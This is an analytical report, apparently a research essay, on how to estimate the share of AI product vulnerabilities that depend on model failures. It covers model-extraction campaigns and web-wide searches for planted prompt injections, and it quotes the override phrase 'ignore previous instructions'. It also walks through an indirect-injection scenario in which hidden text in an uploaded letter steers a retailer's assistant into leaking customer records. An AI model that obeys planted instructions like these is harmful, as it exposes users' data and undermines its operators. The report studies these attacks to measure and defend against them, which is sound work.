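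It is unclear how these campaigns should count towards the model-specific share. OpenAI's case seems to combine model-specific and conventional weaknesses, because the company also fixed a software bug that the operators had used. In the Anthropic cases, most of the answers may have been the same as those an honest customer would have received. The harm came from the volume and purpose of the exchanges, and several of the defences are conventional, such as stricter checks on new accounts. An analyst could count 151 million exchanges as one incident, as thousands of cases of account fraud, or as no vulnerability at all.

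The figures come from companies with an interest in the subject. Anthropic cites its findings in support of US export controls, and OpenAI published no technical evidence for linking part of the July campaign to Moonshot. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) supports the finding that extraction is widespread, naming six companies and describing millions of requests since at least late 2024. But the advisory lists GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. The attributions to particular companies therefore deserve more caution than the broader finding.

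The counts also include only detected campaigns. The US agencies write that the companies spread their requests across several providers so that none would see the whole operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the Alibaba figures, presents its cases as the most notable ones rather than as typical misuse.

Developers can reduce extraction once they find it. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data extracted by about 90 to 99%. A 90% cut lets out ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

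### Instructions planted on the open web

Researchers can also look for injections without waiting for a victim to report one. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked the pages at 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This gave 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Manual checks left 12,075 matches on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

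Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, raised the total to 15,387 injections. An injection could have several purposes:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
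| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

Website operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections in Common Crawl for their own sites, often to deter automated visitors from copying their pages, so most aren't attacks in the ordinary sense. The 13 attempts to obtain data make up less than 0.1% of the total, and nine of those were only for the system prompt. Khodayari and colleagues identify customer-support agents as a main target of these 13 attempts, which puts the retailer's assistant among the products most exposed to them.

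To see whether the instructions worked, the researchers gave each of 100 different injections to 13 models in four page formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Closed-source models did so in five of 800 runs. Another 654 runs ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to pages too long for the model.

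In these tests, the models summarised text and had no tools to misuse or customer records to leak, so none of the 81 successful attacks stole anything. The results also don't show how well a carefully tested attack on one particular assistant would work, because many of the planted texts were crude.

Google searched the same archive for its April 2026 study, using snapshots of two to three billion pages. It matched known phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each passage and then reviewed the results by hand. It found a small number of attempts to steal data, including one that was evidently a website author's experiment, and no significant number of advanced attacks. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google's post gives no totals, so the rise could be a few pages or thousands. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported injections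 on live web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Both archive studies miss pages behind a login, and neither examined private email or uploaded documents, which supply much of what the retailer's assistant and Microsoft's Copilot read. A search for known phrases will also miss injections with unusual wording, and a website can show an injection only to AI visitors.

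Security products that inspect prompts might fill some of this gap. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point regards long prompts as more typical of injections hidden in content. The report gives no figure for how many attacks worked, and false alarms could greatly inflate such a low detection rate. Khodayari and colleagues found that more than half of their phrase matches in Common Crawl were not injections, although Check Point may use a more accurate method.

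### Cobalt's survey

Cobalt surveyed 450 security professionals for its 2026 report. One in five said their organisation had experienced an LLM security incident in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The remaining 43% presumably said no.

The rate would be 20% if none of the organisations with uncertain or missing answers had an incident, and 57% if all of them did. If they had incidents as often as the organisations with definite answers, the rate would be about 32% (20/63).

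Even this range is reliable only if every definite answer is correct. Cobalt's press release doesn't define "incident", so one respondent may have counted an embarrassing chatbot reply and another only a confirmed theft of data. A respondent could also have answered yes because an employee pasted a customer list into an unapproved tool. Someone who answered no may have missed an attack like the one on the retailer. The release presents the result as a share of organisations, but several respondents could work for the same organisation.

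The survey can't show how many incidents involved a model failure. It is better evidence of uncertainty, because 18% of respondents were unsure, almost as many as said yes. We would expect this if attacks on models are hard to notice, but some respondents may not handle incidents. A similar question about ordinary breaches would show whether 18% is unusually high. Another 19% declined to answer, and some of them may know about incidents that their employers have not made public.

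### Rare or unseen?

A simpler explanation for the low counts is that few attacks happen. Google argues that attackers weigh the effort of an attack against its benefits. Prompt injection used to be exotic and difficult, and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

A rough comparison supports this. An attacker with a stolen password for the retailer's database can copy 10,000 customer records at once. An attacker using the hidden letter has to wait for the server to retrieve it and for the model to follow its instructions. At the 1.6% success rate from the summarising tests, 10,000 retrievals would yield about 160 records. A skilled attacker could do much better by testing the letter first, but the password would still be quicker.

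For public web pages, the better explanation is that attacks are rare. The two archive studies didn't rely on victims noticing attacks, yet they found very few serious attempts to steal data. There is no comparable search of email and uploaded documents, so the low number of recorded cases there is much weaker evidence that attacks are rare. Past rarity may also be a poor guide to the future. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work. The extraction campaigns show that well-funded groups will already attack a model at great scale to get its answers.

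Several observations would help to tell the two explanations apart:

- Companies could send harmless test injections to their own assistants without warning the staff who monitor them. If the staff notice 90 out of 100, a low count of real attacks probably means that there are few. If they notice five, the count means very little.
- They could add decoy customers to their records, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to that address would reveal a leak even if the logs contained nothing unusual.
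- Companies that save full prompts could search old documents for hidden instructions and check whether the model obeyed. Finding almost none across many companies would point to rarity.
- If recorded attacks jump soon after companies start saving full prompts, while similar companies see no change, earlier attacks probably went unseen.

Conventional breaches go unreported too. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password can look like an employee, and a company that closes an open database may decide that the risk to customers is too low to report. The legal exemptions apply whatever the cause of the breach. The error in the model-specific share depends on which kind of breach goes unreported more often. Decoy customers could help to measure this, because they can reveal a theft whether the attacker used an injected letter or a stolen password.

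## How unequal discovery and reporting change the measured share

A flaw enters a dataset only if people find, accept and publish it. If these steps are less likely for one kind of flaw, its measured share will be too small. Nobody has measured these differences well, but we can calculate how large they would have to be to change the result.

### The selection formula

The calculation is easier with odds than with shares. The odds here are the number of model-specific flaws divided by the number of conventional ones, so 20 model-specific and 80 conventional flaws give odds of 0.25. The formula is:

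observed odds = true odds × *F* × *A* × *P*

- *F* (found) is the chance that someone finds a model-specific flaw, divided by the chance that someone finds a conventional one.
- *A* (accepted) is the same ratio for the chance that a company accepts a flaw as valid after someone has found it.
- *P* (published) is the same ratio for the chance that an accepted flaw gets a public record.

For each kind of flaw, the number recorded is the number present multiplied by the chances of getting through each of the three stages. Dividing the model-specific total by the conventional total gives the formula. A ratio below 1 for a stage means that model-specific flaws are less likely than conventional ones to get through it.

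The best evidence on *F* would come from tests that search equally hard for both kinds of flaw, and even the MCP server studies only approximate this. Vendors' disclosure policies give some evidence on *A*. Estimating *P* would require following accepted reports and recording which ones became public. CVE rules and hosted providers' habits suggest which way *P* might be skewed, but not by how much.

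The dataset of Wang and colleagues, most of which came from huntr, has 98 LLM-specific flaws and 431 traditional ones, so the observed LLM-specific share is 18.5% and the observed odds are 98/431 = 0.227. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, the acceptance rate was 10 of 14 for prompt injection and 29 of 32 for harm to conventional security goals. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.79, which this example uses for *A*. The example also assumes that *F* and *P* are both 0.5. The product of the three ratios is then 0.1975, the true odds are 0.227/0.1975 = 1.15, and the corrected share is 1.15/2.15, or about 53%.

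All three ratios are assumptions. Even the 0.79 is one, because it comes from the policies of finished products and huntr has its own rules. The next table repeats the calculation with other values, and with the 24 flaws in the same dataset that clearly needed a model's output.

| *F* | *A* | *P* | Combined | Corrected share, from 98 of 529 | Corrected share, from 24 of 529 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
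| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 53% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1 | 2.37 | 9% | 2% |

In the last two rows, researchers are three times as likely to find a model-specific flaw as a conventional one. The records then overstate the model-specific share, so the correction lowers it. In the third row, the biases nearly cancel out.

For the two kinds to be equally common, the records would have to undercount model-specific flaws by a factor of 431/98, or about 4.4, relative to conventional ones. Three stages that each favoured conventional flaws by about 1.6 to 1 would be enough. If "model-specific" covers only attacks that need the model's output, the factor rises to 505/24, or about 21, and each stage would have to favour conventional flaws by almost 2.8 to 1. The claim that most flaws are conventional is therefore much safer under this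 narrower definition.

The formula can't correct for flaws that can't enter the dataset. If a programme rejects every jailbreak, it will record none, however many the product has. The formula also assumes that every record describes a real flaw. Cashdollar and Lefton, researchers at Akamai, warn in *AI in Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that false alarms from AI tools may end up as CVEs. In their example, Claude Code reported a critical command injection in a device's software, but the input was a number, so an attacker couldn't use it to insert a command. A false record like that would raise the conventional total.

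### Which kind is easier to find?

Conventional flaws are easier to find, partly because the tools for finding them are old and cheap. A scanner can test thousands of addresses for SQL injection overnight, and many more testers know how to look for missing access checks than for weaknesses in a model.

Conventional vulnerabilities are also easier to confirm automatically. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, an AI testing tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits fixed, non-AI checks that confirm each finding. Such checks work well when a successful attack leaves an obvious sign, such as the contents of a secret file in the server's reply. It is much harder to write a check that detects when an attacker has manipulated an AI log analyst into not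 raising an alarm.

Anyone who can type can attack a chatbot. Prompt injection is also newer and gets more publicity than a missing access check, so researchers who want attention have reason to look for it. The 6.4-fold rise in prompt injection reports on HackerOne in 2025 is consistent with this, but it could also reflect a rise in the number of assistants that can do real damage.

*F* may vary among model-specific flaws in the same product. Customers and researchers can see the retailer's chat window, and many will try to make the assistant say something silly. Few will think to upload a complaint letter with white text and then wait for someone else's question to retrieve it. *F* could therefore be above 1 for direct injection and well below 1 for indirect injection, and averaging the two would hide the indirect injection flaws, which are more dangerous to other customers.

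### AI-assisted bug hunting in 2026

AI tools have changed how people find flaws so quickly that *F* may differ from year to year. The share of AI-assisted submissions to Wordfence rose from 16% to about 66%. These figures are self-reported, but researchers have little reason to lie because Wordfence pays the same either way.

Total submissions to Wordfence also rose by 453% from October. If 16% of the October reports had used AI, then for every 100 reports in October there would now be 553, about 365 with AI and 188 without. Reports without AI would have more than doubled, from 84 to 188, so AI assistance may not explain the whole increase.

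Submissions to HackerOne grew by 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026. About 25% were exploitable, a rate the company says has held steady. In the McKinsey interview *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said the increase therefore reflects real vulnerabilities and not just noise.

The platform's annual totals show a smaller change. If submissions had been 76% above the previous year's level from February to June, and the share of valid ones had stayed steady, valid reports for the year to June 2026 would have grown by about 32%, but they grew by 9%. The 76% may describe a short peak, or many reports may still have been unchecked when the year ended.

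Public records grew too, with new CVEs rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to a study by Google's threat intelligence group (reported in Greig, 2026). On GitHub, reported vulnerabilities quadrupled in the first three months of the year compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people reporting them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Companies are also searching their own code. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in a July update to its Chrome browser, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

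Most of this growth probably consists of conventional flaws. Sprague told Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar types of bug at scale but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Reports of source-code vulnerabilities to HackerOne tripled in the year to June 2026, while valid AI reports apparently grew by only about 4%.

Discovery is unequal partly because of where people point the tools. Anyone can read open-source code, and Lee explains in *Navigating the AI Wave* that several researchers often run AI scanners on the same HackerOne customers' repositories and submit the same flaws. Researchers can't scan a retailer's private assistant, connected to its own refund tool, in the same way.

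Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 of them were from 2026, so the monthly rate that year was about four times the 2025 rate. These counts don't show how many of them were found by AI tools.

Half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. Attackers exploit the parts of these frameworks that run code, either by prompt injection or with a specially written workflow file. Many of these flaws are hard to assign to one category because prompt injection needs a model, while a workflow file may not. Another 212 were in software that runs and serves models. Nearly a quarter of those came from missing authentication or server-side request forgery, which are conventional vulnerabilities.

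Like Google's audit of TensorFlow, a surge of code scanning could lower the measured model-specific share without any change in the products. Suppose AI tools doubled the number of conventional flaws found in the dataset of Wang and colleagues, from 431 to 862, but raised the number of LLM-specific ones by only a fifth, from 98 to about 118. The LLM-specific share would fall from 18.5% to 12%. The share could rise instead if researchers made more use of tools like AgentFuzz, which write malicious prompts automatically.

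The large number of reports is also changing *A*. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software because most automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). HackerOne had paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, another open-source programme, in March. Programmes like these mainly receive reports of errors in code. If more of them close while programmes for AI products stay open, *A* will rise, and model-specific flaws will make up a larger share of accepted reports.

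### Counting flaws or weighing harm

Even with a complete list of flaws, the measured share would depend on how much weight each flaw gets. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 35% of the LLM-related flaws needed a model. Among critical flaws alone, the share would be 44% or 55%, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the gap in critical ratings is right.

Weighting flaws by CVSS score changes the share much less, because the scale is so compressed. If the 24 output flaws in Wang and colleagues' dataset averaged 9 points and the other 505 averaged 7, the model-dependent share would rise only from 4.5% to 5.8%, even though a flaw with a score of 9 can do thousands of times as much damage as one with a score of 7. Sprague told McKinsey that severity scores also don't reflect the risk in a particular company, which depends on whether a system is exposed to the internet, what data it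 handles and what protects it.

The number of people affected is closer to what most readers care about, but a single breach can decide which category has the larger share. In a hypothetical set of 20 breaches, 15 are conventional and five are model-specific. One affects a million people, and the others affect 1,000 each.

| How the breaches are weighted | Model-specific share |
|---|---|
| By number of breaches | 25% |
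| By people affected, if the largest breach was conventional | 0.5% |
| By people affected, if the largest breach was model-specific | 98.5% |

With so few cases, one breach largely determines the two lower figures. An analyst who weights by people affected should therefore publish the result with and without the largest case.

Exploitation is also concentrated in a small number of flaws. Markovic reports that Google observed attackers exploiting only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about one of the 529 flaws in Wang and colleagues' dataset, and the model-specific share of exploited flaws would be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that flaw was model-specific. The true rate for AI software could be different, and the figure excludes undetected exploitation.

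AI-assisted discovery also affects severity-weighted figures. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes the difference largely to what people use these tools to examine, such as infrastructure and boundaries between privilege levels. If the tools mostly find conventional flaws, they could lower the model-specific share of serious flaws more than that of all flaws.

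### A better study

A study designed to measure the share would start with a random sample of AI products. It could draw the sample from the Gartner product lists that Piao and colleagues used, though these omit assistants that companies build for themselves. The researchers should sample agents separately from simpler chatbots, because the model-dependent share seems to be much higher in agents. They would need each company's permission and should publish how many refused, since companies with weak security may be more likely to say no.

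Testers skilled in each area would spend as many hours on each product's conventional flaws as on its model's behaviour. They would have the same accounts and documentation for both, and would repeat each prompt a fixed number of times because some injections work only occasionally. They would test a copy of the product with invented customer data, and the product's owner would keep the code and model unchanged until testing ended.

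Equal hours don't guarantee equal success, so the researchers would also have to estimate what the testers missed. One method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch, tag and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch have tags. In software, two teams search the same product independently, and the flaws both teams find correspond to the tagged animals in the second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which one team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed to see whether another team also finds them.

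If Team A finds *a* flaws, Team B finds *b*, and *c* flaws are found by both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. The 2018 paper *Inferring the size of the causal universe* calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Suppose Team A finds 15 mixed chains and Team B finds 12, including six that Team A also found. Team A found half of Team B's chains, so it probably found about half of all mixed chains, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 21 different chains, so they missed about nine.

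Here are invented results for all three columns:

| | Conventional only | Mixed | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by Team A | 48 | 15 | 5 |
| Found by Team B | 45 | 12 | 4 |
| Found by both | 36 | 6 | 1 |
| Different flaws found | 57 | 21 | 8 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Share of flaws found | 66% | 24% | 9% |
| Estimated true share | 55% | 27% | 18% |

A model failure was necessary for 34% of the flaws the teams found, but for an estimated 45% of all the flaws present. The teams found 29 of about 50 flaws that needed a model failure (58%) and 57 of about 60 that didn't (95%), so *F* is about 0.61.

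The model-only estimate is very unstable because it depends on a single shared flaw. With two shared flaws, the estimate would have been 10 instead of 20. A real study would need enough products to yield dozens of shared flaws in every column.

The method also assumes that all flaws in a column are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 flaws, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 30 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. Each team would find about 30 flaws, about 25 of them found by both teams, so the formula would estimate a total of about 37 instead of 60.

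Teams that use the same AI tools would make this worse. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that bug hunters who all use the same models have the same blind spots. HackerOne benefits from this argument because it sells access to human researchers, but shared blind spots do affect the estimate, since flaws that both teams' tools miss don't show up in the overlap between their findings. The teams should use different models and methods, and each should look for every kind of flaw.

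False alarms cause the opposite error. If two teams each report 30 flaws and share 10, the estimate is 90. But if 15 of each team's unshared reports were wrong, the estimate should be 15 × 15 / 10, or about 23. The risk is serious with AI scanners. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that when Contrast Security, which sells competing technology, ran three of them on the same code, they agreed on only 5% of findings. A single scanner run three times reproduced just 17% of its own findings. Reviewers would therefore have to confirm every flaw before comparing the teams' lists. They would also need a rule for deciding when two prompt injections are the same flaw, such as whether one repair would stop both.

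The researchers could check the estimates by planting flaws of each kind in the test copies. If the teams found 18 of 20 planted access-control errors but 8 of 20 planted injection routes, *F* would be about 0.44 for those flaws. This check requires planted flaws that are about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to judge in advance.

After the test, the researchers could report every confirmed flaw through the product owner's normal channel and record the response. If owners accepted 45 of 50 reports of conventional flaws and 30 of 50 reports of flaws that needed a model failure, *A* would be 0.67. A year later, the researchers could calculate *P* from the proportion of accepted flaws in each group that had a public record.
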